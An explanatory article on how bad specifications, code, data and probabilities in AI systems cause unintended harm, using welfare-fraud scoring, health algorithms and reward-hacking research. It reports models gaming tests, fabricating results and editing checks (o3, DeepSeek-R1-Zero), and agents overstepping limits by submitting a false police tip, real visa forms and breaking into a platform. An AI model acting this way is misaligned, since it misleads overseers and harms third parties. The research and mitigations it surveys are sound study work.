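# Bad code as a source of harm from AI systems

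## What can go wrong between an intention and a working AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm even if nobody who built, ran or used it meant any. Its makers may have asked for the wrong thing, made a programming mistake, let the system learn a misleading pattern from its data, or misunderstood the probabilities it produces. *Bad code* here means any defect in what the makers of an AI system specified, programmed or let it learn that leads to behaviour they did not intend. This is much broader than the ordinary sense of "code", because much of what governs such a system was not written by a programmer. The easiest way to see where these defects enter is to follow one system from the intention behind it to the decisions people make with it.

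### From an intention to a decision

A public agency that pays benefits might receive 100,000 claims a year, most of them honest, and have enough investigators to check a few thousand. Its managers intend to find the fraudulent claims and leave honest claimants alone, but no computer can act on that intention as it stands.

So the managers and their engineers write a *specification*, an explicit statement of what the system is to do. The specification might be to compute a score between 0 and 1 for every new claim from the claimant's income, household, address and earlier claims, and to send every claim that scores above 0.6 to an investigator. The agency has no record of who really committed fraud, because some fraud is never discovered, so it uses its record of the claims that its investigators judged fraudulent. Those verdicts are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place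 of the thing they want.

The program comes next. It fetches the records, converts their formats and puts the scores on the investigators' screens. The scores come from a *model*, a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers in it. A simple model has a few dozen of these numbers, and the language models behind chatbots have many billions. A procedure called *training* sets the numbers, instead of a programmer. It runs past claims through the formula, compares each score with the verdict on file, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the scores closer to the verdicts, and repeats these steps.

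The *objective*, the quantity that training raises or lowers, gives "closer" an exact meaning. In a system that learns from examples, the objective is called the *loss*, and training lowers it. For a claim on file as fraudulent, a common choice of loss is −ln(*s*), where *s* is the score. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. For a claim on file as honest, the loss is −ln(1 − *s*). Training adjusts the system's numbers to make the average loss over all past claims as small as possible. In a system that learns by trial, such as a program that plays a game for points, the objective is a *reward*, and training raises it.

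The system harms nobody until the final step, when people act on its output. For example, an investigator sees a score of 0.83 on her screen, opens the file and asks for bank statements.

Amsterdam built a very similar system. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes Smart Check, a pilot program that drew on municipal records of addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of how it worked, based on code and city documentation obtained by a group of investigative journalists. The model was trained on past investigations and scored each application using 15 features. Every application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed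 explainer on what we did and how we did it* covers another major European city, where an automated system puts hundreds of welfare recipients under investigation every year.

### Error, fault and failure

Software engineers already distinguished between errors, faults and failures. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, *Systems and software engineering* (2017), gives several definitions for each term. Its leading definition of an *error* is a human action that produces an incorrect result. A *fault*, or "bug", is the manifestation of an error in software, such as an incorrect step or data definition in a program. A *failure* occurs when a system can no longer perform a required function or perform within its specified limits. The standard also describes a failure as "an externally visible deviation from the system's specification".

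A programmer at the agency might forget that the income field holds yearly figures (error) and so write a line that treats the figure as monthly (fault). A claimant who earns €9,600 a year would then appear to earn €9,600 a month, and the system would flag her for hiding income (failure). If the line runs only for self-employed claimants, the fault can be in the program for months without causing a failure, until the first of them applies.

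Usage varies across the literature. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) follows the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie in calling the cause a fault and the resulting bad internal state an error, so the two words swap meanings. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adopts the standard's terms for AI and warns that their meanings differ between standards and domains.

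*Verification* and *validation* both depend on somebody having stated what the system should do. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes how this works for conventional software. Engineers specify either the outputs a program should produce for its inputs or the rules it must follow. Verification then compares the system's behaviour with the specification, and validation establishes that the specification captures what people wanted. For a learned system, engineers fix the behaviour indirectly, by choosing a data set and an objective. A low average loss doesn't determine what the system does with any particular claim. Kroll and Berzins ask what anyone is supposed to verify or validate against without an explicit specification.

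Suppose the agency's system flags an honest claimant who has moved house three times in two years. An auditor finds no error in the code. The program fetched the right addresses, the formula computed the score correctly, and training lowered the loss as the engineers had arranged. The system flagged the claimant because frequent moves and fraud happened to go together in several hundred old cases. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) widens the definition of a bug to cover this by including imperfections in the data, the learning program or the software framework. That tells the auditor where else to look, but the definition still depends on "required conditions" that somebody must have specified.

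A single misclassification may not be a defect. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points out that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning. They usually distrust a model with 100 percent accuracy, because it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. Engineers can therefore seldom identify a defect from one mistake. They have to look at the rate of mistakes or at who suffers them, and even then they can identify a defect only if someone has decided what rate is tolerable.

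Khlaaf approaches the problem from safety engineering, which is also concerned with the harm a system does while meeting its specification. The standard partly allows for this by noting that specifications can contain faults, but it also describes failure as deviation from the specification. On a strict reading, a system that follows a bad specification exactly contains a fault but never fails, even when it wrongly refers people to the investigators. A useful classification therefore has to start with the intention behind the specification.

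### Four kinds of error

One way to classify is by location. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, sort mistakes by whether they arise in a system's input, processing or output, and by whether somebody did what they should not have done or left undone what they should have done. This yields 28 factors, and they concede that the categories are not airtight. The list is good for reconstructing a particular failure. For understanding how the harm comes about, and what would have stopped it, four broader kinds do better, each with a question that somebody could have asked in time. ("Error" is looser here than in the standard, and covers both the human mistake and the defect it leaves behind.)

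The makers of an AI system make a *specification error* when what they ask for differs from what they intend in a way that matters. The agency trains its model to reproduce old verdicts. If investigators used to search one district harder than the others, the verdicts reflect where they looked as well as who cheated. A model that matches those verdicts perfectly does what its makers asked, but it can still miss what they intended. Amsterdam's model learned to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling was prone to subjective interpretation.

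*Does the program do what they asked?* The confusion of yearly and monthly income is an *implementation error*, a difference between the specification and the program or its configuration. Such an error can occur without any programming in the usual sense, as when an administrator types a threshold of 0.06 instead of 0.60.

A *correlation error* occurs when a system relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but not in use. Suppose the agency's old records include a fraud ring whose members all filed on paper. A model trained on those records learns to treat paper forms as a sign of fraud. The ring no longer exists, and most people who still file on paper are pensioners. A difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it handles in use is called a *distribution shift*.

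*Is the probability right, and do people read it correctly?* An investigator who reads a score of 0.9 as a nine in ten chance that a claimant cheated is relying on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. She is right only if nine in ten claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent. A *probability error* occurs when the probabilities are wrong, or when people misread them or act on them as if they meant something else. For example, an official makes a probability error if he stops a payment because he treats a well-calibrated 0.6 as proof.

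Validation and verification, in Kroll and Berzins's sense, correspond closely to the questions about specification and implementation. The other two questions have little place in that older scheme, because people write the rules of conventional software themselves instead of having a training procedure find them. Depending on the kind of failure, the agency must rewrite the specification, correct the program, find better data, or adjust the scores and teach its staff to read them. When the kind is unclear, it helps to ask which repair would have prevented the harm.

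Amsterdam is a fair test of this because the trouble there fits two kinds of failure. Over half of the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", but the city's caseworkers, working without the model, flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The city tried the system on all incoming applications between June and August 2023, hoping for fewer investigations and a higher share of rejections among them. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flag was correct barely changed from the old process. The city shelved the pilot that November.

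A gap between 50 percent and 7 percent is a distribution shift, which suggests a correlation error. It also ruins calibration, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7 percent of real ones do, and that the scores matched the frequencies in the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. The odds before anyone looks at an applicant's features were 1 in the training data and are 7 to 93, or 0.075, in the real population. Scaling the first figure by that ratio gives odds of 0.096, a probability of about 9 percent. An application just over the threshold looked more likely than not to deserve investigation, and on these assumptions the chance was about one in eleven. A true 56 percent would have needed a threshold near 0.94. (The 7 percent is what caseworkers flagged and may not be the true rate, so the result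 shows the size of the effect and no more.)

If the model still ranked applications soundly and only the scale was off, this is a probability error and easy to repair. Lighthouse Reports take that view of the surplus flags, which a higher threshold could easily have removed, but not of everything that went wrong. In an earlier trial, the model had wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens. The city's engineers changed the weights of the training cases, which removed much of the gap. In the pilot the gap reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Moving a threshold changes how many people the system flags but not how it ranks them. The reversal looks more like a correlation error, in which a pattern from the old cases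 did not hold among the new applicants. Lighthouse Reports call the model's deterioration difficult to attribute, so this diagnosis is less secure than the one about the threshold. The two kinds of error need different repairs, and the city would have needed both.

### Harm without malice

Bad code is an unintentional source of harm from AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes three unintentional mechanisms from three intentional ones, which are harm by design, misuse and attacks. A minister who orders a screening system to frighten people out of claiming is causing harm by design. An official who looks up his former wife's score is misusing a system that may work perfectly well, and an intruder who alters the records behind the scores is attacking it. Chanda and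 Banerjee draw much the same line by covering only engineering mistakes and leaving out misuse.

Harm caused by carelessness is hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle, and she treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. If the agency's managers learn in March that the system misreads yearly incomes and leave it running until December, the fault in the program is the same, but it becomes harder to say that nobody is to blame for the people harmed that autumn.

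Two claims about bad code are worth testing against the record. The first is that much of the harm from AI comes from errors like these, without malice. This claim is about the proportion of harm, and it is weaker than the maxim Chanda and Banerjee take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". The second is that the harm grows with the functions people entrust to a system, meaning the tasks they let it perform and the access and authority that go with them. When an agency's system only sorts files, a wrong score wastes an hour of an investigator's time, but once the agency lets the system suspend payments by itself, the same score from the same code can leave a household without money for rent. A system's functions are distinct from its capabilities. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to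 the capabilities of models, and many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose systems, some of which influenced decisions about people's medical care or liberty.

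## Objectives that ask for the wrong thing

A program with no bugs can still do harm if its objective differs from what its makers wanted. Suppose the benefits agency has a backlog of suspicious claims and sets a learning system to decide them. Its managers want correct decisions, but it may take months to find out whether a decision was correct, and for many claims nobody ever does. The number of closed cases is available every week, so the agency uses that as the reward.

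### Closed cases and right decisions

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each possible action. Under policy A, the agency's system reads the whole file, closes 10 cases a week and decides 8 of them correctly. Under policy B, it rejects almost everything after a glance at the first page, closes 40 cases a week and decides 4 correctly. The reward is the number of cases closed, 10 for A and 40 for B, so a training procedure that works perfectly will settle on B. If the managers instead counted +1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, A would earn 8 − 2 = 6 and B would earn 4 − 36 = −32.

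A beats B on the managers' count whatever the penalty for a wrong decision. With no penalty, A scores 8 and B scores 4, and any penalty widens the gap. Mixing the two policies doesn't help either. A system that follows B in a fraction *p* of weeks and A in the rest closes 10 + 30*p* cases a week on average and scores 6 − 38*p* on the managers' count. Any increase in *p* raises the number of cases closed and lowers the managers' count, so a system that improves its reward in small steps gets worse at its job from the start.

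Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, meaning that a system scores well on its objective in a way its makers did not intend. Some of the cases below involve tampering, as the word "hacking" suggests, but policy B only does what earns the reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and co-authors, defines the idea formally. J₁(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) is the expected total under another. The two rewards are *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If J₁ is closed cases and J₂ is the managers' count, A and B meet the definition, because A is lower than B on closed cases (10 < 40) but higher on the managers' count (6 > −32). If no such policies exist, the two rewards are unhackable, and a gain on one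 never comes with a loss on the other.

The paper's main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. On that set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that it gives every policy the same total, or if both rank all policies in the same order. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so if two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, a system that can randomise freely can always make a small change that raises one and lowers the other. Suppose the agency's system makes 20 right and 20 wrong decisions a week and can vary the two numbers separately. Making one fewer right decision and two more wrong ones adds 1 to the closed cases and takes 3 off the managers' count.

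A proxy can be safe for an agency that chooses among a few fixed procedures. Suppose its only options are A and a policy C that closes 12 cases, 10 of them rightly. C beats A on both the score, by 12 to 10, and the purpose, by 8 to 6, so choosing the higher score also picks the better policy. Skalse and co-authors prove that useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist for finite sets of policies, and also for deterministic policies, which never randomise. This does not guarantee that any particular proxy is unhackable, since A and B are also a finite set. The definition also ignores the size of the disagreement. Two rewards are hackable even if they disagree only slightly about two policies that no training procedure would ever find. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in theory, and what matters in practice is how far the score and the purpose can diverge among the policies within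 a system's reach.

### Proxies that came apart from their purpose

The classic example is a program, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards its points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The program instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

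According to OpenAI, it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what engineers want, so they use something easy to measure. It proposed several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and from human ratings of the program's play. Human ratings are also a proxy, though usually a better one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, which looked like a grasp to the human observer. The survey also describes a more recent case, in which several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins at every opportunity. OpenAI had trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "nerdy" personality, and replies that mentioned such creatures happened to score higher. OpenAI then used those replies to train further models,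 which made the tendency worse.

American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which the hospitals used as a proxy for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with their illnesses. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The paper calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* explains that more money is spent on white patients on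 average, so an equally sick Black patient looked less needy.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. More data or longer training would therefore only have reproduced the disparity more exactly, and an engineer who compared the program with its specification would have found nothing wrong. The fix was to change what the program predicted. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84 percent.

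### The question put to the labellers

Even when developers choose the right thing for a model to predict, the model can go wrong if the people who labeled its training data answered a slightly different question. A study in *Science Advances*, described in Scientific American, tested how much the question matters. Aparna Balagopalan, Marzyeh Ghassemi and their colleagues trained pairs of models to decide whether an outfit broke an office dress code, whether a meal broke a school's standards, or whether a comment broke an online forum's rules. The models in each pair used the same rule but different labels. For one model, annotators only described each item, noting for example that a photograph showed a short skirt, and the researchers then marked the photograph as a violation. For the other, annotators read the dress code and judged whether the outfit broke it.

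The models trained on descriptions found more violations because the annotators were more willing to call a comment negative about race or religion than to say it broke the rule against such comments. The researchers suggest that people answer more cautiously when a mistake could hurt somebody. Words such as "short" also leave room for judgement, which people use when they apply a rule but which a list of facts doesn't capture.

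The benefits agency could easily make this mistake. Suppose its clerks have noted "unreported adult at the address" in 120 of 1,000 old files, but would call only 80 of those cases a breach of the rules, because the others involve a student home for the summer or a sister who stayed for a fortnight. A model trained on the notes would learn from 50% more violations than the clerks would find. The study doesn't establish which labels are correct, and an office may want its dress code enforced to the letter. But if the agency wants to reproduce its clerks' judgement, and trains on their notes because they are already available, it has set a harsher objective than it intended.

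### What the instructions left out

Language models get part of their specification in plain words. An *agent*, a language model that can run programs or use websites, may receive a page of instructions on what to do and what to avoid. The model has to decide how to handle anything the instructions don't cover.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on the Philadelphia police website. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents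 go rogue* adds creating accounts and submitting destructive content. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September and published its findings in October. It concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change that view.

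Mint reports that, in one test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form several times. The US State Department said that an Anthropic agent had sent it 20 incomplete visa applications and that it had processed none of them.

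Adding the line "do not submit any form" would probably have prevented the false tip, since nothing indicated that the model was supposed to contact the police, but it would not have been a reliable safeguard. In a different Anthropic test, according to Search Engine Journal, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but still submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, which works whether or not the model understands the page.

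### Systems that can tell what people wanted

Unlike the boat-racing program, which had no concept of a race, current language models know a good deal about what people want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence that this knowledge is not enough to end reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism for measuring the true running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

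METR then tried telling the model more clearly what it wanted. It took one programming task, added a different sentence to the instructions each time, ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the rates:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
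| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, 16 hacks are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 percent, so the table doesn't show that asking for the intended methods made things worse or that the last two sentences helped. It does show that none of the sentences came close to solving the problem. However, METR tested only one model on one task. Across a large set of other software tasks, o3 hacked in only 0.7 percent of runs. METR found hacking more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there.

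A specification includes both the objective a system is trained on and the instructions it gets later, and in these runs the two conflicted. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its score in the test. It had presumably learned in training that high scores were rewarded no matter how it got them, and a sentence in the instructions was not enough to undo that. On this account, the error was in the training objective, which was set months before anyone wrote the instructions.

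*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) supports that account with a comparison of 13 models. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and each can be solved honestly but also offers a chance to cheat. In one, the model had to prepare data, train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and found that the program looked only for three numbers and the existence of a file. It then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

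The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8 percent. The share was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and early training as R1-Zero. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, whereas R1-Zero learned by trial and reward. Thaman concedes that the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is strong evidence about their training as a whole but weaker evidence about rewards alone.

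There is some reason to doubt the exploit rates of zero. When Thaman made the honest solution longer and left the opportunities to cheat unchanged, exploit rates rose in all 13 models, to 1.8 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2 percent for Opus 4.5 and 22.3 percent for R1-Zero. The two smallest increases could be chance, but chance does not easily explain a rise in all 13 models. Rogero cites a later finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6, a successor to one of the two models that had scored zero, tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of another set of tasks. Reward hacking rates depend on both the model and the task, so they are weak evidence about either alone.

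### Whether incompleteness explains anything

O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* observes that nobody can write down reasonable rules for every situation, and that making laws would be much easier if anybody could. This raises an objection to blaming accidents on gaps in a specification. The instructions for a harmless system leave out as much as those for a harmful one, so a gap alone doesn't explain why one system caused harm and the other didn't.

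Every specification is incomplete, so incompleteness alone doesn't explain why a system did harm. Similarly, Skalse's theorem shows that nearly every proxy reward is hackable once the set of policies is large enough. But engineers can test whether a particular gap in a specification caused the harm by filling it, leaving everything else unchanged and seeing whether the harm goes away.

Changing the target mostly fixed the health-care case, removing 84 percent of the excess illness. Adding the missing sentence did not fix METR's case, so its absence explains very little of what o3 did. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports a similar test of eight newer models on nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests. A short instruction against reward hacking lowered the rate from 23.6 to 16.9 percent, so the missing sentence accounts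 for a little over a quarter of the hacking in those runs. The differences among the three results indicate that incomplete objectives explain at least some of the harm.

It also matters whether the makers could have found the gap beforehand with reasonable effort. Anyone who sends an agent to randomly chosen live web pages can expect it to meet a form, because many pages have one. That gap was an error in the ordinary sense. The objection does hold when a gap shows up only through a coincidence that no reviewer would have thought of, because calling it the makers' error then adds nothing. Such cases call for limits on what a system can do in situations its instructions don't cover, since longer instructions would also have gaps.

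### Better tests, proofs and reports

The most direct remedy is to make the score harder to earn in unintended ways. Thaman moved files containing the answers out of the models' reach, protected the scoring programs, checked each step of the work and tightened the rules for valid submissions. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent on average, and the share of tasks the models solved stayed about the same (83.2 percent before, 82.8 after). The benefits agency could do something similar. Every week, an experienced official could re-examine a random sample of closed cases, count +1 and −1, and scale the result up to the full number of cases. On average this gives 6 for policy A and −32 for policy B, the same as the managers' own count. A few dozen hours of an official's time would have been enough for the agency to avoid policy B.

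The official's verdicts are still a proxy, and a system under training will find the kinds of error she tends to overlook. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers cannot put a model in every possible environment, so their evaluations are stand-ins for the behaviour they care about. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no stated rule. That is the right definition, but it means no list of forbidden tricks can be complete, so somebody who knows the intent has to look at how the model reached its score. Thaman expects returns from tighter tests to diminish as models find subtler exploits.

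When developers catch a hack, METR prefers that they repair the scoring function so that the hack no longer earns points. It warns that penalising the model in training also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. For the agency, the repair would mean no longer giving the system points for rejecting claims unread, rather than deducting points when it is caught doing so.

*Formal verification* is a way to prove that software meets its specification for every possible input, instead of testing a sample of inputs. Engineers write the specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a proof assistant checks the proof. The agency could prove, for example, that its software sends every claim with a score above 0.6 to an investigator and no others. Such a proof would rule out a whole class of implementation errors, but it would not fix a reward for closed cases, because policy B is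 very effective at closing cases.

A proof can also show that code meets a specification that is itself wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. Three AI agents wrote their own specifications from the descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the references. When they judged a proof impossible, they explained why. In 80 of the 161 problems, the reference was arguably wrong because it contradicted the description or the test cases. The team behind CLEVER reviewed each finding and accepted them all. In 13 more problems, the description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference.

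Many of the references asked for too little, for instance by not specifying what a program should do with unusual inputs. A program could do the wrong thing and still have a flawless proof that it satisfies one of these. Half is an alarming share, though it comes from a collection of short exercises, and people who verify aircraft software have stronger reasons to check what they are proving. The audit is also encouraging in some ways. An earlier automated check had flagged only 18 of the problems, and a specification in exact language at least lets a critic produce a counterexample, which nobody can do for "find the fraudulent claims and leave honest claimants alone".

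A third remedy is to give the system an honest option when its task is broken. The faulty tests that Gomez used rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong answers, so a model could pass them only by luck or by cheating. It could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the test. Gomez ran all eight models in four arrangements, with 360 runs in each: with a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, with a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating, with the tool and the policy together, and with neither. The models cheated in 23.6 percent of runs with neither, 15.0 percent with the tool, 9.7 percent with the policy and 5.3 percent with both, and they solved as many problems in each case. Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely when they had both the tool and the policy.

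The two that did not were both Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with only the tool or only the policy than it had before. Nine problems are also a small basis for a general claim, and Gomez had left out six other models because they hacked too rarely to be useful in the experiment. Still, the idea fits an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents ran into tasks that were impossible as configured before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

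When a model filed a report, it identified a real fault 99.4 percent of the time. But every problem in those runs had a fault, so the runs don't show how often a model with such a tool would wrongly report a sound test. An agency with 100,000 claims a year would need to know that before it hired people to read the reports. The tool also depends on a visible conflict between the task and the test, and the agency's reward for closed cases produces no such conflict. Under policy B, every case closes and the score rises every week, so a system looking for something to report would find no sign of a fault.

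## Mistakes in the program itself

Even if the benefits agency chooses the right objective, a programmer can make a mistake in the code. In ordinary software, such a mistake often crashes the program or produces a total that an accountant can see is wrong. It is more likely to go unnoticed in a program that learns, because the program still runs to the end and produces scores that are only somewhat worse than they should be.

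### How a model absorbs a fault

Suppose the agency's program treats yearly incomes as monthly ones for every claim, both in training and in use. Every income is then 12 times too large. A simple model multiplies income by a number set in training, so training can make that number one twelfth as large, and the scores come out the same as in a correct program. Correcting the program alone would cause harm, because the model was trained on the larger incomes. A claimant who earns €800 a month would enter the model as 800 instead of 9,600, and the model would score her as if she earned about €67. The agency also has to retrain the model.

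A fault that affects only some claims does more damage. Suppose the program misreads incomes only for the self-employed, who make one claim in ten. The model can't tell who they are, so training fits one rule to both groups. If a correct program would sort 85 percent of all claims correctly, and the fault lowers this to 60 percent for the self-employed, the overall figure is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 82.5 percent. The engineers don't know how well a correct program would have done, and fraud is hard to predict, so they may well be pleased with 82.5 percent.

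*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a fault of this sort in TRL, a free software library that many researchers use to train language models. The library computes a correction factor for every *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. In one setting, a faulty line replaced each token's factor with the average for the whole passage. If three tokens had factors of 0.5, 1 and 3, all three got 1.5. The loss still fell and the reward still rose, as they do in a correct run. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the published specification of the method. Nobody knows how many training runs it affected, and Bajaj doesn't measure how much worse the resulting models were, so the case is better evidence that such mistakes can go unnoticed than that they cause harm.

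### A reversed sign

Some faults make training work against its purpose. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, and its reward is −(*w* − 3)², which is highest when *w* is 3. Training starts at *w* = 1, where the slope of the reward, −2(*w* − 3), is 4. The slope is positive, so increasing *w* will increase the reward. With a step size of 0.1, training adds 0.1 × 4 to *w* and gets 1.4. If a programmer has reversed the sign of the update, training subtracts 0.4 instead and gets 0.6, which lowers the reward.

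| Step | *w*, correct code | Reward | *w*, reversed code | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −2.56 | 0.6 | −5.76 |
| 2 | 1.72 | −1.64 | 0.12 | −8.29 |
| 3 | 1.98 | −1.05 | −0.46 | −11.94 |
| 10 | 2.79 | −0.05 | −9.38 | −153.35 |

The correct code multiplies the distance from 3 by 0.8 at every step. The reversed code multiplies it by 1.2, so the result moves further from 3 each time.

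Whether anybody notices the mistake depends on where the minus sign is. If the mistake is in the step that changes *w*, a chart of the reward falls from −4 to −153, and the engineer can see that something is wrong. But if it is in the reward, the program computes (*w* − 3)² and increases it, so the chart rises (4, 5.76, 8.29, ...) just as it would in a successful run.

A real reversal of this kind occurred in the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and co-authors at OpenAI. They were training a language model to continue book passages in a positive, happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The researchers subtracted a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for text have moved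 from those of the original model. The penalty keeps the text readable. Without it, a model in one experiment produced strings of repeated cheerful adverbs.

While reorganising their code, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have led to incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The invented figures in the table show how two reversals can combine. Each row gives a possible continuation, its rating *r* and its distance *k* from ordinary text. The penalty is 0.2 per unit of distance.

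| Continuation | Intended reward, *r* − 0.2*k* | Whole reward reversed, −*r* + 0.2*k* | Penalty reversed as well, −*r* − 0.2*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent (*r* = 2, *k* = 1) | 1.8 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Vile and fluent (*r* = −2, *k* = 1) | −2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Gibberish (*r* = 0, *k* = 20) | −4 | 4 | −4 |

The cheerful text scores highest under the intended reward, and gibberish scores highest when the whole reward is reversed. The second reversal restores the penalty's proper effect, so vile text in good English scores highest.

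The sign of the reward was reversed, and the labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. The labellers rated the model's output during the run but could not stop it, and their low ratings made the problem worse. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Ziegler and co-authors suggest a remedy based on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. The harm was small because the model was an experiment and not a product.

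### The faults that developers report

Most faults are more mundane than sign errors. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) studied programs that train neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and requests for help from the websites GitHub and Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 developers. From these they collected 375 descriptions of faults specific to such programs and sorted them into 92 types under five headings: the structure of the model, the shape and format of its data, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the underlying software library. The largest heading was training. They then surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault, and at least half had encountered each of 13 of them.

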